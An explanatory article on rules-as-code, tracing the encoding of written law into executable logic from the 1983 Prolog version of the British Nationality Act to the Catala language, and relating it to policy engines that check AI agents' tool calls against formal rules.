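# What rules-as-code projects teach about turning written policies into formal constraints on AI agents

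## What is rules as code, and why compare it with constraints on AI agents?

Rules as code is the practice of publishing or maintaining rules, usually legislation, both in ordinary language and in a form that a computer can execute. *Cracking the Code* (Mohun and Roberts, 2020), an Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) guide for officials, distinguishes "machine-readable" rules, which a computer can search and sort, from "machine-consumable" ones, which it can act on. If benefit rules are machine-consumable, an official can enter a household's income and get back the benefit due.

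Encoding means translating a natural-language rule into a formal language, which has a grammar and meanings exact enough for a machine to execute the rule. The word also refers to the translated rule. The encoder is the person or model that does the translating.

New Zealand's Rates Rebates Act, which gives low-income households back part of their local property tax, makes a convenient specimen. One encoding of it computes the highest income at which a household still gets the full rebate. Simplified, the formula is:

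income limit = allowable income + 8 × (⅔ × (rates − initial contribution) − maximum rebate)

Allowable income is a fixed threshold plus a fixed sum for each dependant. The actual code is a few lines of Python. Wong (2020) prints those lines in *Rules as code*, a Singapore Management University guide to the stages of digitising law, and observes that only a Python programmer who has also read the Act can check them, which excludes most people.

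Diver, in *The impact of code-driven legal technologies*, finds no settled consensus on what "rules as code" covers and describes a range of uses. At the mild end, publishers tag legal documents so that readers can search them. Further along, drafters use software to test a policy while they write it, and agencies run code versions of statutes to deliver services. At the far end, a legislature enacts the code itself as law and machines enforce it. Diver reports that hardly anyone in the field is aiming for this. Most projects fall in the middle, where the legal text remains authoritative and the code accompanies it.

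### Encoding afterwards, or drafting together

Most encoders start with a law already in force. In 2018 a New Zealand government project called Better Rules brought together legislative drafters, policy specialists, business analysts, service designers and software developers for three weeks to work on two statutes, the rates Act and the Holidays Act. They modeled the concepts in each law and how they relate, turned the model into decision trees, wrote out the logic as plain rule statements, and only then wrote code. Mohun and Roberts report that the team concluded a law can be turned into code, but with difficulty if its drafters never had a machine in mind.

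A Canadian team learned why in early 2020, when it spent eight weeks encoding the federal rules on vacation pay, which it had chosen because they were narrow and prescriptive. Scott McNaughton, who led the work, gave medical leave as his example of what went wrong. The regulations contain nothing on how a protected leave affects vacation pay, yet nobody can calculate the pay without knowing. An encoder who finds such a gap after enactment can't amend the regulation, but somebody has to supply the missing rule before the program can be finished.

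The alternative is to draft the text and the code together, so that drafters find gaps like this one while they can still close them. Mohun and Roberts regard this as the fuller version of the idea. Drafters and programmers would work side by side, with the text and the code influencing each other, and the government would publish both once the legislature had passed the law. They also expect this to make it easier to keep one piece of code for each piece of source text, a property called structural correspondence in later sections.

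They found little experimentation anywhere with drafting text and code together, so the evidence for it was thin when they wrote. Jersey's Legislative Drafting Office planned to try the method on a simulated bill and then on a real one. Denmark had changed only the text. Since 2018, an official secretariat there has screened proposed laws against seven principles, including simple and clear rules and the possibility of automated case processing. It had answered about 150 proposals by 2020. Denmark produced no code, which suggests that part of the benefit may come from the discipline of writing for a machine rather than from the program.

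### From symbolic logic to government programmes

The idea is older than the programs. In *Symbolic Logic*, Layman Allen (1957) argued that much litigation arises because drafters fail to convey what they mean. Some ambiguity is deliberate, but he thought that much of it is an accident of sentence structure that drafters could avoid with some elementary logic.

Allen proposed that lawyers write in a "systematically-pulverized" form, halfway between prose and mathematical notation. It breaks a sentence into numbered elements and joins them with six explicit connectives: "and", "not", "if … then", "if and only if", and two versions of "or", one that allows both alternatives and one that does not.

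Allen tried it on section 65 of the Uniform Sales Act, an American model law. Under that section a seller may rescind a sale if three things hold: the goods are undelivered, the buyer has defaulted in one of several ways, and the seller gives notice. The drafter did not make clear whether the seller must give notice or whether notice is only one route to rescission. In Allen's terms, the link could be "if" or "if and only if". The same ambiguity applies to each of the three conditions, so the section has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible logical readings. Allen picked the one he found most reasonable given the neighbouring sections. He also pointed out that his count left out the word "or", which is ambiguous each time it occurs in the section.

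The article is just as useful for the limit Allen set on his own method. He argued that courts fill gaps in statutes because some drafters are inept and some laws have to be general. A drafter may choose a word like "reasonable" for its flexibility. Better logic can reduce the gaps left by inept drafting, but Allen did not think it could or should remove the gaps that general laws need. People who encode rules today keep running into the same limit. In their introduction to rules as code, Ma and Wilson (2021) return to Allen's complaint about syntax.

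Researchers began encoding laws as logic programs in the 1980s. The most famous of these programs encoded the British Nationality Act in Prolog, a language in which a program consists of logical rules. The name "rules as code" came much later, from the Better Rules team in New Zealand. In 2020, Mohun and Roberts described teams in Australia, Canada, France, Germany and Jersey. France had gone furthest in putting encodings to use. Its LexImpact tool let members of parliament estimate the effect of a change to income tax before they voted on it, and researchers there had begun work on Catala, a programming language designed for statutes. Even so, Mohun and Roberts knew of no government that had adopted the approach on a large scale. They wrote that it was still unresolved what legal status the code should have, how to manage its versions, and how to find and correct its errors.

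Work in the United States has concentrated on public benefits. Digital Government Hub's *Digitizing Policy + Rules as Code*, a resource page for people who run benefits programmes, collects demonstrations and research and points to a community of practice for those who build eligibility systems. It also advertises the Policy2Code challenge, which invites teams to test whether generative AI can turn benefits policy into plain language and software code.

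### Agents, tool calls and policy engines

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that takes actions as well as producing text. The model acts only through tool calls, which are structured requests that name an operation, such as booking a flight, and give the details needed to perform it. Ordinary software carries out each request and returns the result, which the model uses to produce its next step. An agent may repeat this loop dozens of times in one task, often with no person watching each step.

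A company that deploys an AI agent normally wants to limit what it does. The company can set out what the agent may and may not do in a natural-language document, called a usage policy, and include it in the model's instructions. But models sometimes misread instructions, and customers sometimes persuade models to ignore them. For a firmer limit, the company can add a policy engine, a program outside the model that checks each agent action against formal rules and allows or blocks it. Companies now build these engines in several ways.

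Suppose an airline's usage policy contains the sentence "The agent must not cancel a flight already flown." An encoder turns it into a rule:

*block* cancel(booking) *if some flight in the booking has the status "flown"*

On Tuesday a customer asks for a refund on Monday's flight and tells a moving story about it. The model issues the tool call to cancel. Before the call reaches the booking system, the policy engine looks up the booking, finds the status "flown" and blocks the cancellation. The model receives a refusal and has to tell the customer. The story doesn't affect the engine's decision, provided that the engine takes its facts from the booking system and not from the model.

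The rule uses a basic true-or-false statement, that a given flight has the status "flown", without defining it further. Logicians call such a statement an atom. Choosing the atoms is a large part of the encoder's job, and it is easy to get wrong. A second encoder, working from the same sentence, might instead compare the scheduled departure time with the clock. Both encoders could fairly claim to have followed the policy, and their rules give the same answer when flights leave on time. But suppose a flight due out at 14:00 is delayed until 18:00, and a customer asks at 15:00 to cancel it. The first rule allows the cancellation and the second blocks it, although the aircraft is still at the gate. The first rule also wrongly stops a passenger who has flown out from cancelling only the return leg, because it blocks cancellation of any part of a booking once one of its flights has flown.

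### The problem they share

Wong's guide describes the better-built legal systems as having three layers: the natural-language text, the rules that someone has extracted from it into an abstract machine-readable form, and a rule engine that executes those rules. Wong was thinking of legislation and secondary regulations, but the description fits a policy engine for an AI agent without alteration. Both settings have an authoritative text in ordinary language, an encoder, a formal rule, and a machine that applies the formal rule and not the text.

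The last of these matters most. A judge or clerk who applies a statute interprets it knowing the facts of the case. For Diver, the central difference between legal rules and code is that people have to interpret a legal rule when they apply it, whereas self-executing code changes things in the world without that step. The encoder has already interpreted the rule, perhaps months before and without knowing about the delayed flight. A machine also applies a mistaken reading as consistently as a correct one, so the mistake may be apparent only to the person it affects.

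People writing rules for AI agents can learn from those who have spent decades encoding statutes and have written extensively about the difficulties. It is less certain how far their experience transfers, because parliaments pass statutes and courts interpret them, while a company such as an airline can quickly rewrite its own policy.

The first question is whether encoders agree on what a text means. Wong warns that competing vendors who build applications on the same legislation may interpret it differently, and would prefer a public body to publish one authoritative engine. The airline's two rules diverged over a nine-word sentence. Experiments can measure how often competent encoders disagree, and over what.

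Where they do diverge, someone needs interpretive authority, the recognised power to settle what a rule means when readers disagree. Courts hold it for legislation, though Diver notes that people may treat a benefits calculator's output as legally accurate even when it is not. Inside a company, it may be much less clear who holds it. The legal department wrote the policy, an engineer wrote the rule, and a customer-service manager has to deal with the passenger.

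Some terms are hard for anyone to encode. Wong restricts the guide to "relatively black-and-white" rules, such as a limit on the height of a storey, and leaves out principles such as the maxim that whoever comes to equity must come with clean hands. A term is open-textured if nobody can fully settle in advance how it applies to new cases, such as "good character" in a nationality statute or "reasonable excuse" in a penal one. Usage policies contain open-textured terms too. If the airline lets its agent waive a fee "in exceptional circumstances", the booking system has no field the engine can check to see whether the circumstances are exceptional.

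Finally, encoded rules have to be updated when the written policy changes. According to the Digital Government Hub, each organization that runs a digital system for American benefits translates the rules itself and repeats the work whenever they change. Mohun and Roberts hope that governments will one day amend an official encoding once and send the change automatically to everyone who uses it. A company with one policy and one engine has an easier task, but someone still has to make each update. If the airline relaxes its refund terms and no one edits the rule, the engine will keep enforcing the old terms.

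## What did the 1980s encoding of the British Nationality Act show?

In the summer of 1983, researchers at Imperial College London translated most of the British Nationality Act 1981 into rules that a computer could run. They wanted to know whether the logic behind the Prolog language was expressive enough for legislation. *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) gives several reasons for choosing this statute. The act had created new classes of citizenship amid controversy, and the researchers hoped that a formal version would clarify part of the argument. They also acknowledged that the act suited their method, because it relied less on other law than most statutes do and had taken effect only on 1 January 1983, so there was not yet a body of court decisions on it.

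### From section 1(1) to a rule

A Prolog program consists of definite Horn clauses, which are rules of the form

A if B₁ and B₂ and … and Bₙ

The conclusion A is a single atom, and so is each condition B. A rule with no conditions states a fact, such as "William is father of Peter". A list of conditions with no conclusion is a query. Prolog applies the rules backwards, so to establish A it tries to establish each B in turn, and each B may be the conclusion of another rule. Full first-order logic also allows conclusions of the form "A or C" and "not A". Horn clauses exclude both, which lets a machine reason with them much faster.

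Section 1(1) makes a person a British citizen if the birth took place in the United Kingdom after commencement (the day the Act took effect, or any later day) and if, at that time, the father or mother was either (a) a British citizen or (b) settled in the country. The conclusion is easy to pick out, and so are the conditions on place and date. The two uses of "or" need more work, because a Horn clause joins its conditions only with "and". The solution is to write one rule for each alternative. Two short rules say that Z is a parent of X if Z is X's mother, and that Z is a parent of X if Z is X's father. Paragraph (a) then becomes, in a slightly compressed notation:

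```
citizen(X) if
    born_in_UK(X)
    and birth_date(X, D)
    and on_or_after_commencement(D)
    and parent(Z, X)
    and citizen_on(Z, D)
```

Paragraph (b) needs the same rule with "settled" in the last line. To avoid this repetition, the encoding defines an intermediate concept, having a parent who qualifies under section 1(1) on a given date, with one rule for citizen parents and one for settled parents. A single rule then covers the whole subsection.

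The encoding covered the rest of the Act in the same way, from the top down. It began with British citizenship, replaced it with its conditions, and replaced those with simpler conditions until it reached statements that the Act leaves undefined. These became the program's atoms. The program could look up or calculate some of them, such as whether one date falls after another, and it prompted the user for others. It assumed that vague terms such as "good character" applied and gave a qualified answer, such as that Peter is a citizen if he is of good character. A few atoms depended on other law. For example, deciding whether somebody had the right of abode under the Immigration Act 1971 required a human expert or an encoding of that Act.

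### Dates and section numbers

Encoding section 1(3) required replacing the rule for section 1(1). Section 1(3) concerns children born in the United Kingdom who are not citizens "by virtue of subsection (1) or (2)". They may register as citizens if, while they are still minors, a parent becomes a citizen or settles in the country and somebody makes an application. To apply this, a program needs a record of the subsection under which a person holds citizenship and of when events happened. The conclusion citizen(X) contains neither.

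"The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program" therefore changed the rule's conclusion to "X acquires British citizenship on date D by section 1.1" and rewrote the rule for section 1(2) to match. This change required a further rule connecting acquiring citizenship to having it. Under that rule, a person is a citizen on a given date, under a given section, if the person is alive on that date, acquired citizenship under that section on or before it, and has not lost citizenship in between by renouncing it or being deprived of it.

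Adding a date also meant that Sergot and colleagues had to decide when a person becomes a citizen, which the Act does not spell out. For section 1(1) they chose birth. Section 1(2), which covers abandoned newborns, was harder. The Act treats such a child as if it met the conditions of section 1(1), which points to the date of birth, but nobody can expect to know a foundling's exact date of birth. They used the date the child was found. They called this a reasonable approximation, since a newborn cannot have lain undiscovered for long, and noted that it was easy to change. The difference will seldom matter, but a programmer still made a small legal decision, and a reader of the finished rule would not know that there had been a choice.

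Later parts of the Act required further repairs to the encoding. Section 48 covers children whose parent dies before they are born, and a few extra rules handled it. Section 50 makes a man the father of his legitimate children only, while a woman is the mother of all of hers. Section 47 allows a child to become legitimate when the parents marry. A man can therefore become a child's father under the Act after the birth, so "is a parent of" also needed a date in every rule that used it. "The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program" describes the process as trial and error and reports that such repairs became harder as the number of rules grew.

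"The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program" compares its rules to the axioms of a mathematical theory. Mathematicians can prove a theorem rigorously from axioms, but they have no equally rigorous way to justify the axioms. Similarly, a program can prove from the rules that a person is a citizen, but no program can prove that the rules match the Act. The paper treats this limit as unavoidable, and its reasoning applies to any encoding.

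A sample consultation in the article shows what the finished rules could do. The user asks whether Peter is a British citizen on 16 January 1984. The program prompts for Peter's date of birth (3 May 1983), whether he has died, whether he was born in the United Kingdom, and who his father is. At the last prompt, the user can type "why" to see the chain of rules that led to the question. The father is William, born in 1952. William's citizenship also depends on the Act, so the program works through the ways he might have acquired it. He was born too early for section 1(1), and he had not been adopted or found abandoned. But on 31 December 1982 he held the old citizenship of the United Kingdom and Colonies and had the right of abode, which made him a British citizen on commencement under section 11(1). Two more answers establish that Peter has never renounced or lost his citizenship, and the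 program confirms that he is a citizen under section 1(1). If the user types "how", it prints the steps of the proof.

### The abandoned infant

Plain Horn clauses have no "not", and the Act is full of exceptions. The encoding therefore used an extended form that allows negated conditions, interpreted as negation as failure, which means "not Q" holds when every way of showing Q fails.

Section 11(1), which made William a citizen, is subject to section 11(2), which excludes certain people. The program has a separate rule for who is excluded, and its rule for section 11(1) requires that section 11(2) does not exclude the person. If the program cannot prove that William is excluded, it treats him as not excluded. This approach suits ordinary exceptions well, and it is sound as long as the available rules and facts are complete, which logicians call the closed world assumption.

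Section 1(2) broke it. Under that subsection a newborn found abandoned in the United Kingdom after commencement counts, "unless the contrary is shown", as having been born there after commencement and as having a parent who was a citizen or settled. The authors' first version of the rule ended with these two conditions:

```
    and not [X was not born in the UK on or after commencement]
    and not [X was not born to a parent who qualifies]
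```

Each condition contains two negations. If both have their classical meaning, they cancel out, and the last condition requires proof that the child has a qualifying parent. Section 1(2) would then add nothing to section 1(1).

Suppose instead that both are negation as failure, and that somebody has found a baby on a church step whose parents nobody can identify.

1. The program tries to show that the baby has a parent who qualifies. It has no parents to work with, so the attempt fails.
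2. Because the attempt failed, the inner negation succeeds, and the program concludes that the baby was not born to a qualifying parent.
3. The outer negation needs that conclusion to be unprovable. The program has just proved it, so the condition fails.
4. The rule fails, and the baby does not acquire citizenship under section 1(2).

The drafters clearly wanted the opposite result. They wrote section 1(2) for babies like this one, but the rule denies the baby citizenship because of the same lack of information that the subsection was meant to excuse.

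"The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program" argues that the two negations in "unless the contrary is shown" must differ. The outer one is a failure to show something, and the inner one is a negative that somebody must positively establish. The phrase makes the child a citizen if nobody can show that the parents do not qualify. Negation as failure instead lets the program conclude that the parents do not qualify if nobody can show that they do. The two formulas look alike but put the burden of proof on opposite sides.

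Prolog could not express a classical negative, so the team looked for equivalent positive statements. This was easy for the condition about the birth, where "not born in the UK" became "born outside the UK" and "not born on or after commencement" became "born before commencement". For the baby to be a citizen, the program had to fail to prove either of these. For the parents, the team wrote a rule that a child was not born to a qualifying parent if Z₁ is the father, Z₂ is the mother, and neither qualifies. If either parent is unknown, the program cannot complete that proof, and the baby is a citizen immediately.

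The remaining question was when an identified parent does not qualify, which requires that the parent was neither a British citizen nor settled when the child was born. To define "not a British citizen" explicitly, the program would have had to rule out every route to citizenship in the Act. "The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program" treats this as possible in principle but hopeless in practice. The program instead asked the user, but only after both parents had been identified and everything else about the case was resolved. The user could open a second consultation about each parent for help, but the program still relied on the user to answer a question about citizenship, which was the kind of question it was built to answer. The paper calls this treatment "not entirely satisfactory", though good enough for most practical purposes.

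The example also revealed a gap in the Act. Suppose the police trace the baby's parents a year later and find that neither was a citizen or settled. The contrary has now been shown, so a conclusion that rested on the absence of information would have to be withdrawn. Sergot and colleagues found no provision for this and suspected that the drafters had not thought of it.

### What a missing fact or a prohibition means to a program

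Three years later, Robert Kowalski, one of the group, returned to negation in *The Treatment of Negation in Logic Programs for Representing Legislation*. The paper explains that an encoder who relies on negation as failure writes only the "if" half of a definition, but the program behaves as though the "only if" half were there too. Given a rule that a person is a citizen *if* certain conditions hold, the program also treats the person as a citizen *only if* those conditions hold, whether or not anyone meant that.

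The drafters did sometimes intend the Act's rules to be exhaustive. Section 37(4) states that after commencement nobody can have Commonwealth citizenship, or the status of British subject, except under the Act. Kowalski proposed that encoders likewise declare the rules for a concept complete once they have written them all, and that the program use negation as failure only for concepts with such a declaration.

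Companies face the same choice. Sergot and colleagues suggested that an airline might use their techniques for its refund rules. The airline's rule from the previous section blocks a cancellation if any flight in the booking has the status "flown". If a fault leaves the status field empty, the engine cannot show that the passenger has flown, and the cancellation goes through. An encoder could instead write a rule that allows cancellation only if every flight has the status "not yet departed", and an empty field would then block it. The written policy does not settle which rule the airline wants. Somebody has to decide who loses out when information is missing, as the drafters of section 1(2) did.

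Prohibitions are hard to encode for a different reason. Section 40 lets the Secretary of State deprive people of citizenship in certain situations, but subsection (5) forbids it unless the minister is satisfied that it is not conducive to the public good for the person to remain a citizen. An encoder might write this as an ordinary rule: if the minister has deprived someone of citizenship, then the minister is so satisfied. Kowalski points out that this rule would not constrain the minister. Given a case where the minister had deprived someone of citizenship, the program would infer that the minister was satisfied, so a violation would look like compliance.

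He proposed to treat subsection (5) as an integrity constraint, a term from database theory for a statement that must hold in every state of the data. Here, the minister must never have the power to deprive a person of citizenship without being satisfied on the public good. If the other rules would grant the power when the minister is not satisfied, the power is removed and the minister's opinion stays the same. An encoder can achieve this by adding "and the minister is satisfied" to each rule that grants the power. The result runs as an ordinary logic program but looks less like the Act.

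That method works when the encoded rules produce the conclusion that needs blocking. It fails for "ordinarily resident", which the Act does not fully define. Section 50(5) provides that a person is not ordinarily resident while in breach of the immigration laws, but the user supplies the information about residence, so there is no rule to amend. The encoder has to add the exception to every rule that uses the concept, and finding them all is harder in a long text. Kowalski also found provisions that no rule of this kind could capture, such as section 44(2), under which the minister need not give reasons for a discretionary decision.

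### "But for his having died"

One clause of the Act applies to anyone who acquired citizenship by descent, and also to anyone who "would have done so but for his having died" or renounced an earlier citizenship. The second condition is counterfactual, meaning that it depends on what would have happened if the facts had been different. Such conditions are difficult to reason about because it is unclear what else to change along with the one fact. For example, a man who died in 1982 might have emigrated or given up his nationality if he had lived.

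Sergot and colleagues argued that the drafters meant the phrase as an abbreviation rather than anything so open-ended. A drafter who wants to extend a long list of conditions to people who have died can write "but for his having died" instead of repeating the list. The encoders therefore expanded the phrase into two sets of rules, one for people alive at commencement and another for people who had died earlier but had met all the other conditions before death. A man with the old citizenship and the right of abode who died in November 1982 never became a British citizen, because the status did not exist yet, but he satisfies the second set.

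Reconstructing the rules that the phrase implies took a thorough analysis of the Act and added substantially to the number of rules, which was the work the drafter had been trying to avoid. The paper calls this work "extremely tedious". One shortcut was for the program to temporarily delete the fact of the man's death, run the normal rules, and put the fact back. That gives answers, but the rules no longer state the law in a form that anyone can read as logic. A sounder alternative was to write rules about what follows from a given body of information, so that the information could vary from one condition to the next.

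These are all ways of programming the answer once the encoder knows what the phrase means. The encoders' main difficulty was finding out what the drafter had intended, which the phrase did not make clear.

### How much they built

Fariba Sadri, then a student, translated about 50 of the Act's 73 pages into about 500 rules in July and August 1983, without expert legal assistance. Those pages contained the four parts that define the kinds of citizenship, along with the definitions and schedules those parts needed. She left out amendments to other Acts, repeals, offences and some of the minister's discretionary decisions.

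Only part of the encoding ever ran as one program, because the group's microcomputers had too little memory. The group spent most of October and November working on this problem. By December 1983 they had a demonstration of about 150 rules, on the acquisition of British citizenship, running on a machine with 128 kilobytes. They estimated that 512 kilobytes would hold the whole encoding. Suitable systems were on the market by the time they published, but they had gone on to encode other regulations and had not moved the program across.

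The project showed that one person without legal training could, in two months, produce a readable encoding of a difficult statute, close enough to the original for a reader to compare the two. The group tested the program on a limited number of real and hypothetical people and never meant to develop it into a working service. Home Office officials who had helped draft the Act saw the program and remarked that such a tool could help in drafting. The group also found less ambiguity than they had expected and usually had little trouble identifying the intended reading, but they were judging their own readings. They describe no independent encoding of the same sections and no systematic check by nationality lawyers, so the experiment doesn't measure how often the rules were right.

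Sergot et al. acknowledged that they had applied rules mechanically to individual cases and had not addressed the "much more difficult problem of simulating legal reasoning". *The British Nationality Act as a logic program (Sergot et al. 1986)*, a later assessment by the computational law research project COHUBICOL, classes the program as a proof of concept and identifies further limits. The encoding treats the Act in isolation from other legal provisions that might affect its meaning, and it contains no case law. COHUBICOL also warns that a user's reading of a vague concept may differ from that of the courts and tribunals, which alone can settle its meaning authoritatively.

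### Leith's attack and the replies

The most hostile response came within the year, when *Fundamental Errors in Legal Logic Programming* (Leith, 1986) attacked the idea that a computer could represent law through its written rules alone. *The Computer Journal*, which published the article, felt the need to distance itself from it. Philip Leith made the case again, more calmly, in *The Rise and Fall of the Legal Expert System* (Leith, 2010).

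Leith mainly attacked the view that most law is a settled core of rules with some doubt at the edges, which he thought the programmers, and the lawyers who encouraged them, had taken from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Leith holds that law is "agonistic", meaning that legal positions develop through confrontation. Each side presents its evidence and its reading of a statute, and a judge chooses between them. He finds it ludicrous to imagine two lawyers presenting a judge with rival computer printouts. He supports his view of law with interviews that he and John Morison conducted with barristers. One said that almost every case depends on the judge. Another, who worked on licensing, a field governed by statute, said that the courts had defined every word of the statute in earlier decisions.

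The interviews are good evidence about disputes that reach a barrister but weaker evidence about law in general, because people take a case to a barrister when there is something to dispute. Peter's case leaves nothing to dispute, since anyone who accepts the facts about him and his father will conclude that he is a citizen. The program is useful because it reaches that conclusion and shows the steps. The barrister on licensing makes the more damaging point. The Nationality Act had no case law in 1983 because it was new. As courts interpreted its words, an encoding of the text alone would have become less accurate as a statement of the law, even if no one had changed the Act or the program.

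Leith also accused the programmers of misunderstanding logic. He quotes the first version of the rule for section 1(1) and objects that the logical "if … then" differs from the ordinary one, citing the philosophers Susan Haack and P. F. Strawson. This criticism is weak. Leith calls the rule a counterfactual and treats counterfactuals as simple logical implications, which they are not. "The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program" had treated counterfactuals separately and described them as hard. The gap between logical and ordinary conditionals also does little harm when a program uses a rule only to draw a conclusion from conditions it has already established. The program's "if" does go badly wrong where negation as failure adds an unstated "only if", but Kowalski, not Leith, explained that problem.

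The dispute spread to *The Guardian*, which printed an article by B. Bloomfield in March 1987 and one by Kowalski in April. Marek Sergot, the 1986 article's first author, returned to it in a 2002 portrait of Kowalski. By Leith's account, Sergot found Leith wrong on most or all counts. Leith complains that the portrait leaves out the later decline of logic programming, and quotes Kowalski's 2001 admission that the field had failed to keep some of its most ambitious promises. But Kowalski was writing about the hope that logic programming would provide new foundations for computing and replace conventional languages, and the success of a language like Java is weak evidence about whether section 1(1) can be written as a Horn clause.

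The 1986 article disclaims any attempt to simulate legal reasoning, which answers much of Leith's attack on it. But he also cites a 1982 paper in which Sergot wrote that an encoded law "can function as a program which interprets the law". Leith is right to object to that sentence, because people did the interpreting. In the summer of 1983, Sadri and her colleagues chose a date for the foundling's citizenship and decided what "but for his having died" was short for. Users also interpret the law when they answer the program's questions. If two people disagree about whether Peter's father was ordinarily resident in the country, the program will reason correctly from whichever answer the user types.

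## How does Catala follow the structure of a statute?

When the Imperial College group reached section 1(3) of the British Nationality Act, they had to rewrite their rule for section 1(1). Encoders often have this problem because drafters state a general rule first and qualify it later, sometimes many paragraphs later. Catala is a programming language designed around this way of drafting. Denis Merigoux, a computer scientist at the French research institute Inria, developed it with other programmers and with lawyers. The project started from an analysis of statutes by one of those lawyers, the American tax professor Sarah Lawsky.

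*Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) describes the language and its trial use on American tax law and French family benefits. The language is meant for statutes that amount to a calculation, such as those on taxes, pensions and benefits, where officials seldom have to use judgement. Errors in programs that carry out these calculations can do great harm. The abstract of a talk at ECOOP (2026), a programming-languages conference, classes such programs as critical software and cites the failed pay systems for Canadian civil servants and French soldiers. The French failure left some military families with a paycheck of three cents.

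### General rule first, exceptions later

The main example in the 2021 paper is section 121 of the US Internal Revenue Code, which exempts some or all of the profit on the sale of a home from income tax. In paraphrase, it begins:

- (a) The seller pays no tax on the gain if, during the five years before the sale, the seller owned the home and used it as a principal residence for periods adding up to two years or more.
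- (b)(1) The exclusion cannot exceed $250,000.
- (b)(2)(A) For a couple filing a joint return, the limit is $500,000 if either spouse meets the ownership test, both meet the use test, and paragraph (3) bars neither.
- (b)(2)(B) For other couples filing jointly, the limit is the sum of the limits each spouse would have had if they were not married.
- (b)(3) Paragraph (a) does not apply if the seller has already benefited from it on another sale in the previous two years.
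- (b)(4) A surviving spouse who sells within two years of the death keeps the $500,000 limit, if the couple met the conditions of (2)(A) just before it.

Someone who stops reading after (a) will think the whole gain is tax-free. Each later paragraph changes the meaning of an earlier one, and (2)(A) depends on (3), which comes later.

In most programming languages, a program typically runs through a list of tests from the top and takes the first that succeeds, so the programmer has to put the most specific case first and the general case last. In Panthéon-Sorbonne's *Interview with Denis Merigoux and Liane Huttner on the CATALA project*, Merigoux describes this structure as the opposite of a statute's. A programmer who writes section 121 in such a language has to put the $250,000 from (b)(1) in the last branch, below conditions drawn from three other paragraphs, so no piece of code corresponds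 to a single piece of the statute. *Turning Tax Law into Computer Code* (Merigoux, 2022) lists this scattering among the main difficulties of existing tax software. The lawyers who check that software see test cases and never discuss the code.

In a Catala file, the encoder copies in one paragraph of the statute, writes the code for it directly underneath, and moves on to the next. That gives structural correspondence, and it also helps with updating the code when the law changes. In simplified notation, the code for the two limits looks like this:

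```
(b)(1)      gain_cap = $250,000

(b)(2)(A)   exception:
            gain_cap = $500,000  if paragraph_A_applies
```

When the encoder reaches (b)(2)(A), they leave (b)(1) unchanged and add a second definition, marked as an exception to the first. Logicians call a rule like (b)(1) defeasible because its conclusion holds unless an exception or a stronger rule overrides it.

The code doesn't match the statute's structure perfectly. Paragraph (a) determines an amount, and (b)(1) then caps it. The 2021 encoding of (a) therefore calculates an "uncapped" exclusion, although (a) does not mention a cap. An encoder who had not read ahead would have had to go back and rename the variable. By the end of 2022, Catala allowed a single variable to pass through named states, such as uncapped and then capped. This is tidier, but the encoder still has to know about the cap in advance.

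### The default expression

Before running the program, the compiler (the software that translates Catala into an ordinary programming language) collects all the definitions of a variable, wherever they appear in the file, into one default expression:

⟨ e₁, …, eₙ | condition :- result ⟩

Each e is an exception, and each may be another default expression with exceptions of its own. The program evaluates the exceptions first, and then:

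1. If exactly one exception yields a value, the whole expression takes that value.
2. If no exception yields a value and the condition is true, the expression takes the result.
3. If no exception yields a value and the condition is false, the expression is empty, written ∅. An enclosing expression treats an empty exception as one that does not apply.
4. If two or more exceptions yield values, the program stops with a conflict error.

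The two definitions of the cap become one expression nested inside another:

⟨ ⟨ | paragraph A applies :- $500,000 ⟩ | true :- $250,000 ⟩

If paragraph (A) does not apply, the inner expression is empty by rule 3 and the outer one gives $250,000 by rule 2. If paragraph (A) applies, the inner expression gives $500,000, and rule 1 makes that the cap.

The idea comes from default logic, which studies conclusions that a reasoner may draw until something contradicts them. A default has the form *a* : *b* / *c*, which means that *c* follows if *a* holds and *b* is consistent with everything known. Two defaults can lead to contradictory conclusions, so a later version of the logic ranks them. Lawsky argued that this ranked version suits statutes best. Catala uses a restricted form of it, in which the encoder sets the ranking by writing the word "exception" in the program. If an exception has its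 own exception, the encoder labels each definition and names the one it overrides. Merigoux and his co-authors found that such cases occur in real statutes, but rarely.

Catala treats missing information in two ways. A sum of money has no value until a definition supplies one, and a program that needs the value without a definition stops. A yes-or-no condition is false unless a rule makes it true. This default is close to the negation as failure that caused trouble with the abandoned infant, and it again determines who loses when records are missing. If a seller has lost all evidence of having lived in the house, the list of residence periods is empty, the total is zero days, and the program does not apply the exclusion.

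### Section 121 with numbers

Suppose Anna, who is single, bought a house on 1 January 2017, lived in it throughout, and sold it on 1 January 2021 at a gain of $350,000. The statute requires two years of ownership and use, which the encoders converted to 730 days because a Treasury regulation fixes a year at 365 days for this purpose. Under the same regulation, the periods of ownership and use need not overlap, a point subsection (a) does not address.

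Anna owned and used the house for 1,461 days, so she meets both tests and her exclusion before the cap is the full $350,000 gain. She is not filing a joint return, so the program caps the exclusion at $250,000 and leaves $100,000 to be taxed. Merigoux and colleagues print the log of a run with the same dates and gain. The log lists each intermediate result with the paragraph of the statute that produced it.

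Now suppose Anna is married to Ben, who has lived there just as long, and they file jointly. Neither has used the exclusion in the previous two years. Paragraph (A) applies, so the cap rises to $500,000 and the couple pay no tax on the gain.

If Ben moved in only on 1 January 2020, he has 366 days of use and fails the test. Paragraph (A) requires both spouses to pass, so the couple fall under (B), which adds the limits each spouse would have if they had never married. Anna's limit would be $250,000 and Ben's would be zero, because he would get nothing under (a). So the couple's cap is $250,000, and they pay tax on $100,000.

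Paragraph (B) is a counterfactual, like "but for his having died" in the British Nationality Act. The Imperial College group handled that phrase by writing a second set of rules by hand. In Catala, the rules for a single person sit in a unit called a scope, which works like a function, so an encoder can run it once for each spouse and add the results. Paragraph (4) also requires running rules again, but as of a different date. Suppose Ben dies after the couple have met the conditions of (A), and Anna sells 18 months later at the same gain. The program checks the conditions as of the date of death and, because the couple met them then, applies the $500,000 cap. If she sells after 30 months instead, the cap is $250,000.

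If Anna had more than one home, somebody has to decide beforehand which was her principal residence, as with "ordinarily resident" in the Nationality Act program.

### When two exceptions apply

Suppose the encoder of (b)(2)(A) forgets the word "exception". The file then contains two definitions of the cap with equal standing, and the compiler treats both as exceptions to an empty base case:

⟨ ⟨ | true :- $250,000 ⟩, ⟨ | paragraph A applies :- $500,000 ⟩ | true :- ∅ ⟩

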